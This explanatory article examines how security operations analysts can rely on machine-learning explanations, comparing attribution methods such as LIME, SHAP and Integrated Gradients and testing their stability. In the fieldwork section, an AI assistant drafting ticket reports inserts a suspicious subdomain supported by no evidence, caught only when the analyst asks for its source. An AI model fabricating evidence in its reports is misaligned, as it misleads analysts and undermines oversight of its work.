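# How far security analysts can rely on explanations from machine learning systems

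## What an explanation does in a security operations centre

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that watches an organisation's computers and networks for attacks and responds to the ones it finds. Software does most of the watching, flagging suspicious files, logins, emails and network connections. Much of this software uses a machine learning model, trained on past examples, to score each new event by how closely it resembles an attack. A score alone gives an analyst little to work with, so many products add an explanation, which may be a list of the measurements that raised or lowered the score, or a few sentences of ordinary language. An explanation method is the procedure that produces the explanation. How far an analyst can rely on an explanation depends a good deal on the decision the analyst has to make with it.

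### The path of an alert

Detection starts with software on individual machines (endpoints) and at points in the network. When a rule matches, or a model's score passes a threshold, the software raises an alert. A central security information and event management (SIEM) system collects the alerts and the logs behind them. Users also report possible incidents. In a survey of 444 practitioners for the SANS Institute, a training organisation, 86% of respondents named endpoint alerts as a trigger for a response, 78% named automated SIEM alerts and 77% named reports from users (Crowley, 2026, *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights*).

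The next step is triage, where an analyst first decides whether to close an alert or investigate it further. The most junior staff usually do this. SOCs commonly sort analysts into three tiers, though no formal standard prescribes this. *From Hype to ROI* (Casoria, Araldo and colleagues, 2026) uses working definitions in which tier 1 follows documented playbooks and has up to two years' experience, tier 2 correlates evidence across systems, and tier 3 supplies deep technical expertise. Each tier can have only a few people, as the baseline SOC in SANS Institute's *SANS SOC Survey 2025* (2025) has ten full-time staff.

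Analysts spend most of their triage time looking things up, and only a small fraction of it judging whether an alert is an intrusion or something ordinary that happened to match a rule. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes the routine in a university SOC where two of the researchers worked shifts as tier-1 analysts. The analyst looks up an outside address in a reputation service, searches the SIEM for the internal machine that contacted it, traces that machine's temporary network address to a physical device, and finds the device's owner in a register. Each lookup needs the result of the one before.

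Analysts also tend to rely on assumptions about an alert without considering all the relevant evidence. Kersten, Beelen and colleagues (2025) often observed this in *A Field Study to Uncover and a Tool to Support the Alert Investigation Process*, in which five junior analysts at a commercial SOC thought aloud during 400 investigations, including some of attacks that the researchers had replayed into the sensors. The researchers sort the evidence into four kinds: whether the alert matters for the client, what other alerts surround it, how the internal machine has been behaving, and signs of the attack itself. An explanation of a model's score can cover only what the model measured, which will rarely include all four.

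The two outcomes of triage carry different risks. Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* that an escalated alert gets a second reader, while a closed one may get no further review. An analyst who judges malicious activity harmless misses an attack (a false negative), and the attacker carries on. The opposite mistake is a false alarm, which takes up somebody's time.

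After escalation, more experienced analysts establish the scope and cause of the incident. The team then contains the attack, for instance by cutting a machine off the network, before removing what the attacker left behind and restoring service. NIST, the US standards institute, lists the stages as Detect, Respond and Recover in its guidance *Incident Response*.

People may read the same explanation at several of these points. At triage, the analyst reads it next to the score while other alerts wait. At escalation, a tier-2 analyst reads it in the ticket and can easily mistake it for something a colleague has already checked. During response, a manager may cite it as grounds for disabling an account. The engineers who maintain the model also read explanations, usually in bulk and away from the queue, to look for faults in the model. *SoK: Explainable Machine Learning for Computer Security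 Applications* (Nadeem, Vos and colleagues, 2022) classifies these readers as model users and model designers, and adds attackers as a third group. Of the security studies it covers, 58% aimed to assist users, but researchers had run user studies in only 14% of cases.

### Alert load and the use of AI

How carefully analysts read an explanation depends on how many alerts are in the queue. *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (Yang, Chen and colleagues) provides the most detailed measurement of alert volume, though it is a few years old. It covers 115 million network alerts from the SOC of a US supercomputing centre between 2018 and 2022. The centre received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, and about 0.01% of all the alerts were connected with a successful attack. Benign triggers, where a rule matched correctly but the activity was legitimate, made up 49%.

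Suppose a model screens 10,000 such alerts, of which one is real. If it passes on the real one and wrongly passes on 1% of the rest, the analyst receives about 101 alerts, of which 100 are false alarms. So when an analyst reads a persuasive reason to suspect an attack, the alert is usually a false alarm. Explanations also can't help when an attack triggers no alert. In the same data, network alerts could not reveal four of the eleven successful attacks in the period.

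More recent figures come largely from companies that sell AI to SOCs, and they are hard to reconcile. TechSpective's *Your SOC Is Investigating Less Than Half Its Alerts Every Day* (2026) covers a Ponemon Institute survey, commissioned by the vendor Crogl, that found an average of 4,330 alerts a day, with seven staff to handle them and 37% investigated. In another vendor survey, Prophet Security's *State of AI in the SOC 2026* (2026), the median organisation receives roughly 100 alerts a day, the mean is close to 1,000, and a thorough investigation takes about 75 minutes on average. *Security leaders are embracing AI in the SOC* (Kelly, 2026) cites a third survey, from the vendor Dropzone AI, which found that 55% of alerts are never investigated.

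Thirty-seven per cent of 4,330 alerts is about 1,600, which gives seven people on an eight-hour shift roughly two minutes for each. Either "investigated" means a glance in one survey and a full inquiry in another, or the respondents are counting alerts at different stages of filtering. Casoria and colleagues note that no single standard governs which metrics a SOC should adopt, so both are possible. SANS Institute's *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (2026), which a vendor sponsored, calculates that spending ten minutes on each of 4,500 daily alerts would occupy nearly 94 analysts working without breaks.

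Researchers who worked with the SOC of a large internet company give a steadier picture of the work per alert. Li, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *SherAgent*, found that filtering still left hundreds of high-priority alerts a day for manual investigation, at 10 to 20 minutes each. (The paper's abstract speaks of thousands, so even here the count depends on what one includes.)

Crowley found that 79% of respondents use AI or machine learning tools, but only 36% have made them part of a defined SOC workflow. The other 43% use them without one, and Crowley worries that many of these analysts produce results they cannot validate. This survey also has commercial sponsors, though it does not belong to a single vendor. Dropzone AI, which is a vendor, reports that 39% of respondents have AI in full production.

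### Attributions and written rationales

The two main forms of explanation in these tools are attributions and written rationales. An attribution is a number that represents how much one input feature raised or lowered the model's score. Methods such as SHAP, LIME and Integrated Gradients calculate attributions in different ways. A written rationale is a reason that a language model generates in ordinary language.

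In a hypothetical alert, a workstation in an accounts department keeps connecting to an outside server, and a detection model scores the traffic 0.91 on a scale from 0 to 1. The explanation method starts from a baseline of 0.05, which here is the model's average score for ordinary traffic, and divides the 0.86 difference among five features.

| Feature | Contribution | Running total |
|---|---|---|
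| Baseline | | 0.05 |
| Bytes sent | +0.31 | 0.36 |
| Packets sent | +0.08 | 0.44 |
| Regular timing | +0.27 | 0.71 |
| Newly registered destination | +0.22 | 0.93 |
| Hour of day | −0.02 | 0.91 |

The contributions sum to 0.86, and adding that to 0.05 gives 0.91. The volume of data, the regular timing and the new destination raised the score, while the midday hour lowered it slightly.

A correct total is no evidence that the explanation is correct. If the figures for bytes and packets were swapped, the total would still be 0.91, as it would for any five numbers that sum to 0.86. The +0.31 also does not mean that the score would have been 0.60 if the workstation had sent an ordinary amount of data, because features can affect a score in combination. A score of 0.91 means a 91% chance of an attack only if somebody has checked that about nine in ten alerts with such scores turn out to be real.

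In a written rationale for the same alert, the analyst might read that the workstation is sending large amounts of data at fixed intervals to a domain three days old, that this fits malware stealing files, and that the team should isolate the machine. The rationale is easier to read than the table and contains more. The domain's age is a fact the analyst can look up, the link to malware is an interpretation, and the recommendation to isolate the machine is advice.

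A language model can produce such text in two ways. It may put another model's attributions into words. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) describes this use as a natural bridge between the numbers and the analyst, but either model can introduce an error. The language model may instead query the logs itself, reach its own verdict and give reasons for it. Tsegai and colleagues chose language models for triage because an analyst can inspect these reasons and override them.

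Analysts seem to accept some parts of a machine-written report and reject others. Banstola and colleagues built an assistant that gathered evidence and drafted the report for each ticket. On 108 tickets, analysts kept at least some of the draft's text in 91% of cases but agreed with its verdict in only 67%. The assistant called 40 alerts uncertain, and analysts closed 26 of those as harmless. Fifteen of the 26 came from one signature for a type of network tunnel that students at the university in the study routinely set up. The analysts knew this, but the assistant could not find it with any of its tools. The percentages measure agreement rather than accuracy, because the analysts chose which tickets to give the assistant and read its draft before they decided.

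### Four questions that are easily confused

When an analyst says an explanation "looks right", they may mean that the verdict is right, that the explanation describes the model correctly, that it is the same explanation as last time, or that it was useful. In the case of the accounts workstation, any one of these can be false while the others are true.

A good explanation can help an analyst discover that the model's verdict is wrong. Suppose the workstation is running a backup service that the IT department bought last week. The service sends a lot of data, on a schedule, to a newly registered domain. The explanation correctly identifies these as the features the model used, and it comes out the same on every run. The analyst sees the new destination near the top of the list, calls IT and closes the alert as a false alarm. Only evidence from outside the model, in this case the call to IT,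 could establish that the verdict was wrong.

Faithfulness is how well an explanation describes what the model used. Suppose the workstation is infected and the model's high score came almost entirely from the new destination, but the explanation method credits mostly bytes and timing. The analyst checks the timing, finds it suspicious and rightly escalates, so nobody notices that the explanation was wrong. Later, an attacker uses an old domain and the score drops sharply, which no reader of those explanations would have expected. Someone has to test the model itself to detect the fault beforehand, because it won't show up in the incident logs.

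Stability is how little an explanation changes when someone recomputes it, alters the input trivially or retrains the model. Bytes sent and packets sent are correlated features, meaning they rise and fall together, so a model can use either. Suppose engineers retrain the model overnight, and it now relies more on packets for the same traffic. The contribution from bytes falls from +0.31 to +0.07, and the contribution from packets rises from +0.08 to +0.32. The score is still 0.91, each explanation is faithful to the version of the model it explains, and the analyst escalates either way. But a colleague who compares the two tickets may conclude that the attacker has changed tactics.

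An explanation can be faithful, stable and attached to a correct verdict, and still not help the analyst reading it. If the screen shows "feature 17: +0.31", the analyst learns nothing beyond what the score already conveyed. Nadeem and colleagues found studies that had replaced feature names with integers in this way. Banstola and colleagues' assistant at first reported the results of its lookups as text. The text was correct, but analysts would not accept it because they could not tell a real result from an invented one without repeating the lookup. They were much more willing to accept the results once the assistant attached screenshots of the source pages. An explanation can also help in one respect but not another, which is why *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (2026) measured accuracy, time, mental effort and trust separately in its triage experiment.

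Over-reliance is accepting a system's output when it is wrong. Suppose the workstation is leaking files, but the model scores the traffic at 0.12 and the rationale describes a routine backup to an approved provider. An analyst with two minutes to spare closes the alert. The organisation misses the attack, and the ticket records a plausible explanation. Crowley sees the greatest AI risk in a SOC as less a bad tool than "an analyst who trusts one". Under-reliance also happens, and Ndichu and colleagues warn that opaque systems can lead to too little trust as well as too much.

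On one ticket in the university fieldwork, the assistant listed a suspicious subdomain that appeared neither in the alert nor in any lookup. It had the same form as the real indicators, and nothing in the draft marked it as different. The analyst discovered the fabrication only by asking the assistant for the subdomain's source.

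## Choosing an explanation method

The right method depends on what the reader will do with the explanation. An analyst about to close an alert needs an explanation within seconds, especially when the model has judged the activity harmless, because a mistake there means a missed attack. An analyst directing an investigation needs a short list of things to look up, such as a destination or a process, and can wait half a minute for it. An engineer debugging the model can wait overnight but has to see what the model used, even if it makes no sense. If a model detects malicious PDF files partly by their paper size, an explanation that lists paper size first helps the engineer but wastes an analyst's time.

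Access to the model also limits the choice of method. Black-box methods only require sending inputs to the model and reading its scores, so they work on a vendor's product. White-box methods require the model's internal parameters, so the team that trained the model usually has to run them.

### How the methods compute attributions

A simplified version of the accounts workstation shows where the methods part ways. The model here has two features, the volume of data sent (v) and the newness of the destination (n), each running from 0 for ordinary traffic to 1 for the value in the alert. Suppose the score is

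f(v, n) = 0.05 + 0.10v + 0.20n + 0.50v²n

Ordinary traffic scores 0.05. High volume alone raises the score to 0.15, a new destination alone raises it to 0.25, and the two together raise it to 0.85. Most of the increase to 0.85 comes from the combination, and an explanation method has to divide that part between the two features.

**LIME** fits a simple model to the behaviour of the complicated one near a single alert. As Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) describe it in *Why Should I Trust You?*, the method creates variants of the alert by switching features off at random, runs the model on each variant, and gives more weight to variants that resemble the original. It then finds the linear model g that minimises

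Σ π(z) [f(z) − g(z)]² + Ω(g), with π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

The sum runs over the variants z, D is the distance between a variant and the alert x, and Ω limits the number of features in the explanation. The coefficients of g are the attributions. The width σ determines how far from the alert a variant can be and still count. In the example, a narrow σ makes the fit depend almost entirely on the alert itself and the two variants with one feature switched off. Volume then gets 0.85 − 0.25 = 0.60 and newness gets 0.85 − 0.15 = 0.70. With a very wide σ, all four combinations count equally, and the attributions fall to 0.35 and 0.45.

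LIME is a black-box method and fairly quick. Ribeiro and colleagues used 5,000 variants of an input to explain a prediction from a forest of 1,000 decision trees, which took under three seconds on a laptop. The method assumes that a linear model can approximate the original model near the alert. Ribeiro and colleagues warn that there may be no faithful explanation of this type where that assumption fails. A large fitting error can indicate this problem, and a tool could display the error.

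**SHAP** takes its rule from game theory, where Shapley values divide a payout among players. It adds the features one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the change in score that each feature brings:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

M is the number of features, S runs over all sets of features that exclude feature i, and f(S) is the expected score when only the features in S are known. Volume adds 0.10 if it comes first and 0.60 if it comes after newness, so its attribution is the average, 0.35. Newness gets the average of 0.20 and 0.70, which is 0.45. The two attributions add up to 0.80, the difference in score between the alert and ordinary traffic.

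*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) states that only one additive attribution method has three properties: the contributions add up to the score, an absent feature gets zero, and a feature's attribution never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes more. This result holds for a given way of removing features, which someone still has to choose. Most often, removed features are replaced with values from background data as though the features were independent. When features are correlated, as bytes and packets are, this produces unrealistic inputs, such as a workstation sending a gigabyte in three packets.

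The exact sum needs a score for every subset of features. Five features have 32 subsets, while 295 features have a number of subsets 89 digits long. Kernel SHAP, the black-box version, therefore samples subsets and fits a linear model as LIME does, with different weights:

π(z) = (M − 1) / [ C(M, |z|) · |z| · (M − |z|) ]

Here |z| is the number of features still switched on, and C(M, |z|) is the number of ways to choose that many. With five features, a variant that keeps only one gets the same weight, 0.20, as a variant that keeps four. LIME gives the variant with four much more weight because it is closer to the alert. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) reports that the choice of weights significantly changes how the methods divide non-linear effects among features. TreeSHAP is a faster algorithm for decision trees and forests that uses their structure.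 *Beyond Detection Accuracy* (2026) cautions that LIME and SHAP describe associations inside a trained model, and neither establishes that a feature caused anything.

**Integrated Gradients** (IG) starts from a baseline input x′ and moves in a straight line to the alert x, adding up how sensitive the score is to each feature along the way. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) defines it as

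IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ ] dα

In the example, v and n both equal α along the line. The sensitivity to volume is 0.10 + α², which integrates to 0.43. The sensitivity to newness is 0.20 + 0.50α², which integrates to 0.37.

| Method | Volume | Newness | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, narrow σ | 0.60 | 0.70 | 1.30 |
| LIME, very wide σ | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| SHAP | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
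| Integrated Gradients | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.80 |

SHAP ranks the destination first and IG ranks the volume first, although every figure in the table is correct. SHAP uses only the scores for the four combinations of "ordinary" and "observed" values, while IG also uses the scores in between, where the squared volume term affects the result.

Integrated gradients (IG) needs access to the model's parameters and a model with gradients, so it suits neural networks but not decision trees, whose scores change in jumps. It also needs a baseline input for comparison, and in network data a row of zeros may not describe any real connection. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that the mathematical arguments for IG fix the path from baseline to input in advance. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) notes that attributions along other paths add up to the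 same total.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and DeepLIFT are related white-box methods that pass the score back from a neural network's output to its inputs, keeping the total constant throughout. DeepLIFT distributes the difference between this score and the score for a reference input. Both methods are fast because they need little more than one backward pass.

**LEMNA** is a black-box method that Guo, Mu and colleagues (2018) designed for security models in *LEMNA*. It replaces LIME's single straight line with a mixture of K lines, so that it can follow a boundary that bends:

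f(x) ≈ Σ πⱼ (βⱼ · x + εⱼ), for j = 1 to K

Each line has a share πⱼ, a set of coefficients βⱼ and a noise term εⱼ. The attributions are the coefficients of the line that fits the alert. For sequences, such as the bytes of a program, LEMNA adds a penalty (the fused lasso) that pulls the coefficients of neighbouring items together. This assumes that neighbours matter jointly, which is reasonable for the bytes of one machine instruction but meaningless for a list of app permissions in arbitrary order.

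### Rules and counterfactuals

Some methods explain a verdict with rules instead of numbers. Anchor searches for an if-then rule, such as "if the app reads the subscriber's identity and does not load web pages, the verdict is malware". It keeps a rule only if at least a set share of the variants that satisfy it get the same verdict as the sample, then picks the remaining rule that covers the most variants. LORE uses a genetic algorithm to generate variants on both sides of the verdict, trains a small decision tree on them, and takes its rule from the branch that contains the sample. An analyst can check each condition in a rule against the raw event. But a rule doesn't show which condition mattered most, and the search is slow.

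A counterfactual describes a change that would have reversed the verdict, ideally the smallest one. With an alert threshold of 0.5, the smallest change to a single feature of the workstation's traffic that would do so is lowering the volume from 1 to about 0.61. The search for a counterfactual has to stay within traffic that could exist. Counterfactuals suit an analyst who wants to know how close the decision was, or an engineer studying false alarms. Nadeem and colleagues describe one group that explained an intrusion detector's mistakes by searching for the smallest changes to the misclassified inputs that would make the detector classify them correctly. They also cite a proof that counterfactual methods which are insensitive to small changes in the input will, for some inputs, suggest a change that does not reverse the verdict.

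### What the comparisons found

*Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security* (Warnecke, Arp and colleagues, 2019) was the first broad test of explanation methods on security models and is still a common starting point. It tested six methods on four neural networks: Drebin+ and DAMD, which detect Android malware; Mimicus+, which detects malicious PDF files; and VulDeePecker, which finds security flaws in source code. One of the methods, plain gradients, measures only how sensitive the model's score is to small changes in the input that triggered the alert.

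The researchers used six criteria. For accuracy, they deleted the top-ranked features and measured how much of the score remained, so lower is better. Sparsity is high when few features carry the credit. Stability is the overlap between the top features of repeated runs, with 1 meaning identical. These are averages over the four systems:

| Method | Accuracy (lower is better) | Sparsity (higher is better) | Stability | Seconds per input |
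|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.431 | 0.886 | 1.000 | 0.3 |
| LRP | 0.454 | 0.873 | 1.000 | 0.05 |
| LIME | 0.582 | 0.772 | 0.353 | 0.21 |
| Gradients | 0.600 | 0.867 | 1.000 | 0.005 |
| LEMNA | 0.702 | 0.612 | 0.289 | 180 |
| SHAP | 0.823 | 0.757 | 0.279 | 4.8 |

Warnecke and colleagues recommended IG and LRP, or LIME when the model's parameters are unavailable. They rated all six methods weak on robustness to attack, based on other researchers' experiments. When the parameters were unavailable, another option was to train a copy of the model on its predictions and explain the copy with LRP. The top ten features then overlapped with those from the original model by about 70% on Drebin+ and 55% on Mimicus+. This was better than the results from the black-box methods, although such an explanation describes the copy rather than the original model.

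Completeness, the sixth criterion, matters most for closing alerts. LIME, SHAP and LEMNA can explain a verdict only if some of the input variants they test get the opposite verdict. Switching off a suspicious feature easily makes malware look harmless, but switching off features of a harmless app rarely makes it look malicious. Only 31% of the harmless apps in the Drebin data had at least 5% of their variants classified as malicious, and SHAP returned only zeros for one harmless app. An analyst who relies on these methods may therefore have no explanation for a harmless verdict, where a mistake would let an attack through.

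The explanations proved most useful for debugging. In all four systems, Warnecke and colleagues found shortcuts, features that predict the label in the training data but have nothing to do with security, contributing strongly to predictions. Drebin+ treated the combination of a touchscreen, a launcher icon and internet permission as a sign of a harmless app, though malware has these too. Mimicus+ used the number of US-letter-sized boxes in a PDF, and VulDeePecker gave weight to semicolons and brackets. Mimicus+ also depended heavily on JavaScript, which appeared in 88% of the malicious files and 6% of the harmless ones. That link is real, but an attacker who avoids or disguises JavaScript might escape detection.

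Fan, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Can We Trust Your Explanations?*, compared LIME, SHAP, LEMNA, Anchor and LORE on Android malware from 2010 to 2018. In their opening example, all five methods explained the same classifier's verdict that an app was malicious. LIME and LEMNA assigned the permission to read text messages, READ_SMS, attributions of +0.0110 and +0.2553, so it counted towards the verdict. SHAP assigned it −0.0854, the largest figure in that explanation, so it counted against the verdict. Anchor and LORE produced rules with no condition in common.

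For the same app and the same random forest, the five methods' top features had an average overlap below 0.3 in each of five malware collections. When Fan and colleagues reversed the values of the top features to see whether the verdict changed, LIME did best and LEMNA worst. LIME took 0.5 to 1.6 seconds per app, compared with 52 to 156 seconds for Anchor and 71 to 216 for LORE. Explaining all the samples with Anchor and LORE took nearly two months.

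Fan and colleagues concluded that LIME suited malware analysis best. This is compatible with Warnecke and colleagues' preference for IG and LRP, because Fan and colleagues tested only black-box methods, which work on any model. Both groups ranked LIME first among the black-box methods on most measures, and neither found much reason to recommend LEMNA. Guo and colleagues, who invented LEMNA, had reported much higher fidelity for it than for existing methods, partly on a PDF malware detector. When Warnecke and colleagues rebuilt that detector, LEMNA scored 0.405 for accuracy and LIME scored 0.257, where lower is better. They also had to rebuild LEMNA, so their code may partly explain the different result, but their finding deserves more weight because they invented neither method.

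Newer comparisons have produced different rankings. In *Evaluating explainable AI for deep learning-based network intrusion detection system alert classification*, Kalakoti, Bahşi and colleagues (2025) tested explanations of a neural network that sorted real alerts from a university SOC in Estonia into important and irrelevant. They replaced groups of features and measured how well each method's attributions correlated with the resulting change in score. The correlation was 0.76 for DeepLIFT, 0.42 for LIME, 0.40 for SHAP and 0.18 for IG. DeepLIFT and IG ranked first and last, although Warnecke and colleagues had left DeepLIFT out of their comparison because it is so closely related to IG. On another measure of faithfulness in the same study, IG came second.

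Kalakoti and colleagues also gave methods higher scores for highlighting five features that the SOC's analysts considered important, and DeepLIFT again scored highest. This is a reasonable test of whether analysts will recognise an explanation, but a poor one for debugging, because a method that correctly showed the model relying on a shortcut would score lower.

In November 2026, El-Mahmoud, Rivas and colleagues, in *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection*, examined the artificial inputs on which these methods depend. Many describe impossible traffic, for instance a connection that does not use the TCP protocol but carries TCP flags. The researchers ran LIME, SHAP, IG and DeepLIFT on four intrusion datasets, first in standard form and then with changes designed to respect the rules of the protocols. For a neural network, the faithfulness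 scores were:

| Method | Standard | Protocol-aware |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| IG | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| LIME | 0.28 | −0.07 |

With the protocol-aware versions, IG and DeepLIFT swapped ranks and LIME's score turned negative. These versions changed the sampling, the baselines and the repair of invalid inputs together, so it is not yet known which change was responsible.

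SHAP ranked last for accuracy in Warnecke and colleagues' test and first in El-Mahmoud and colleagues'. IG ranked first in Warnecke and colleagues' test but last in Kalakoti and colleagues', and LIME ranked first in Fan and colleagues' but last in El-Mahmoud and colleagues'. The studies used different models, data, baselines and measures, and any of these differences could have caused the reversals. A team can use published rankings to draw up a shortlist, but it has to test the shortlisted methods on its own model.

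### Whether disagreement means that a method is wrong

Two correct attribution methods can disagree, as the workstation example shows, and can even give the same feature opposite signs. Nadeem and colleagues take disagreement as a sign that explanations do not match what the model does, but this is only sometimes right. Suppose an app scores 0.5 for malware if it neither reads text messages nor collects the subscriber's identity. Reading messages alone lowers the score to 0.2, because ordinary messaging apps do it. Collecting the identity alone raises it to 0.6, and doing both raises it to 0.7. For an app that does both, LIME with a narrow σ gives READ_SMS +0.1, since the score would drop from 0.7 to 0.6 without it. SHAP averages that +0.1 with the −0.3 from adding READ_SMS first, which gives −0.1.

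The permission adds 0.1 to the score given everything else in the app, but its average contribution over all the orders in which the features could be added is −0.1. An analyst investigating this particular app almost certainly wants the first number. It is unknown whether this happened in Fan and colleagues' app, because they did not publish the scores needed to check. A team with a similar case can switch the permission off and see which way the score moves.

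Other disagreements do indicate a fault. Two programs that estimate Shapley values with the same background data should get the same numbers, and a large gap means that at least one has used too few samples or contains a bug. Querying a model on impossible inputs is also a fault, at least for a SOC. El-Mahmoud and colleagues prove that a method which queries models only on valid traffic must give the same explanation for any two models that respond identically to that traffic. A method that also uses invalid traffic can give different explanations for models that behave identically on every real connection. On one dataset, the rankings from standard LIME and SHAP for the same type of network had a weak negative correlation (−0.137).

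Agreement between methods is also weak evidence. The protocol-aware versions of IG and DeepLIFT agreed almost perfectly on one dataset, at 0.971, but they explained the same network from the same kind of baseline, so a bad baseline would make both wrong. It therefore makes little sense to run several methods and average them or trust whatever they share. It is better to write down the question first, choose the method and baseline that fit it, and keep both fixed. An analyst who sees opposite signs for a feature on a ticket should treat its direction as unknown and go back to the raw event.

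### Models simple enough to read

Much of this trouble disappears if the model is simple. Without the combined term in the workstation example, LIME, SHAP and IG would all give 0.10 for volume and 0.20 for newness. In any linear model, a feature's attribution is its weight multiplied by its distance from the baseline. Lundberg and Lee, who created SHAP, write that the best explanation of a simple model "is the model itself". Nadeem and colleagues recommend using simple models wherever possible. Otherwise, they recommend proving that the explanation is equivalent to the model, which they say is still uncommon in security.

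The usual objection to simple models is that they detect less. Fan and colleagues' results give a rough estimate of the difference, because they also trained a nearest-neighbour classifier, which judges an app by the ten most similar apps in its training data. An analyst can at least look at those ten. On one collection, this classifier missed 9.4% of the malware, compared with 4.2% for the random forest, and it would raise 63 false alarms per 10,000 harmless apps, compared with 4. The difference looks smaller when missed attacks and false alarms are combined in the F-measure, which was 0.926 for the classifier and 0.977 for the forest. On the other four collections, the classifier raised roughly twice as many false alarms as the forest. Fan and colleagues mostly used default settings and did not test a small decision tree, so a carefully built simple model might do better.

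Simple models also have limits. A decision tree with thousands of branches is no easier to follow than a neural network, and a linear model can split its weight arbitrarily between correlated features, such as byte and packet counts. A simple model can learn a shortcut as readily as a complex one, such as a rule based on paper size, but an engineer who can read the rule has a good chance of spotting it before deployment.

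It makes sense to train a simple model first and compare its missed attacks and false alarms with those of a more complex model on the team's own data. If the difference is small, the team can use the simple model and doesn't need to test an explanation method. If the simple model misses twice as many attacks, it is a poor choice for triage, even though it is easy to explain. It may still be useful for a narrow task with few features, such as deciding which scheduled file transfers need a human check.

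### A selection table

The methods below are the ones to test first.

| Decision | Model and access | Method | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close an alert | Neural network, parameters available | DeepLIFT, LRP or IG; usually well under a second | Results depend on the baseline or reference |
| Close an alert | Decision trees or forest | TreeSHAP | Correlated features can share credit misleadingly |
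| Close an alert | Scores only | None without further evidence; LIME and Kernel SHAP often fail on harmless verdicts | An empty explanation can look like reassurance |
| Direct an investigation | Scores only | LIME, with the error of its fit on display; a few seconds | Impossible inputs; depends on σ |
| Find out how close a verdict was | Scores, plus rules for valid events | Counterfactual | The suggested change may be unrealistic |
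| Debug a model | Neural network, parameters available | IG or LRP, run in bulk on both verdicts | An engineer must still recognise a shortcut |
| Debug a model | Decision trees or forest | TreeSHAP, combined over many events | Shows association, not cause |
| Any of these | Few, meaningful features and freedom to retrain | A small decision tree or linear model | May miss more attacks |

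## Testing whether explanations stay the same

After shortlisting a method, a team still has to check whether it explains the same alert the same way each time. The explanation can change when the team recomputes it, makes a trivial change to the input, or retrains the model. These causes are worth testing separately because they need different remedies. For example, drawing more samples reduces random noise but doesn't prevent changes caused by retraining.

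### How to measure a change

Suppose engineers retrain the model that flagged the accounts workstation and then generate a new explanation for the same traffic. The score is still 0.91, but the explanation now attributes less of it to bytes and more to packets.

| Feature | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Bytes sent | +0.31 | +0.09 |
| Packets sent | +0.08 | +0.30 |
| Regular timing | +0.27 | +0.27 |
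| Newly registered destination | +0.22 | +0.22 |
| Hour of day | −0.02 | −0.02 |
| Bytes and packets together | +0.39 | +0.39 |

The simplest measure is the overlap between the top features. The top three were bytes, timing and destination, and are now packets, timing and destination. The two lists contain four different features and share two of them, so the overlap is 2/4 = 0.5. Some researchers divide by the length of the list instead, which gives 0.67, so a test report has to state the formula. Any two top-three lists drawn from five features share at least one, while two random top-ten lists drawn from 115 features share less than one on average. A pass mark of 0.8 is therefore much easier to reach by luck on a model with few features than on one with many.

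Rank correlation uses the whole order. Spearman's version is

ρₛ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / [n(n² − 1)]

where n is the number of features and d is how many places each one has moved. Bytes fell three places and packets rose three, so ρₛ = 1 − (6 × 18)/120 = 0.1. Kendall's τ takes the number of pairs still in the same order, subtracts the number of reversed pairs and divides by the total. Five of the ten pairs reversed here, so τ is 0. On a scale where 1 means identical, both figures suggest two unrelated explanations, though three of the five contributions haven't moved at all. In a model with hundreds of features, the shuffling of features with almost no influence can swamp a rank correlation, so it makes sense to calculate it only for the features that analysts see.

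A sign change is more serious than a swap, because evidence for an attack becomes evidence against one. The example has no sign changes. If the contribution of the hour of day had gone from −0.02 to +0.01, that would count as one, but it would be too small to matter. A team can exclude such cases by ignoring contributions smaller than the method's own random noise.

None of these measures shows how the change would affect an investigation. An analyst who sees bytes at the top will probably suspect stolen files and look at what the workstation opened and how much data left the network. If packets are at the top, the same analyst might suspect a covert tunnel carrying many small messages and start with the process that opened the connection. If the workstation triggers one alert before the retraining and another after it, a tier-2 analyst may even think the attacker has changed tactics and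 report that the theft has stopped. The raw byte and packet counts are the same in both tickets, but the analyst has to think to check them.

### Random sampling inside the method

To measure random noise, a team keeps the model and the alert fixed and runs the method at least 20 times with different random seeds. If the method also picks its background data at random, that data should vary between runs too. Integrated Gradients, LRP and TreeSHAP do not sample once the baseline or background is fixed, so they should produce the same explanation every time. If they don't, something else in the software is changing. LIME and Kernel SHAP use random sampling, which is why they scored low for stability in Warnecke and colleagues' comparison.

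Since neither the model nor the alert has changed, the explanation should stay the same between runs, and the threshold can be strict. Suppose that over 20 runs the average contribution is +0.31 from bytes and +0.27 from timing, each with a standard deviation of 0.03. If the errors are independent and roughly normal, the gap of 0.04 has a standard deviation of 0.03 × √2, or about 0.042, so about 17% of runs will rank timing above bytes. Using four times as many samples per run would halve the standard deviations and reduce this to about 3%. If analysts always start with the top feature, the team might require the same top feature in 95% of runs. If two features are too close to meet that standard, the screen can show them as tied.

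Fixing the random seed makes every run identical, which helps analysts reproduce the explanation in an old ticket. It doesn't make the explanation more reliable, because each run uses the same arbitrary sample.

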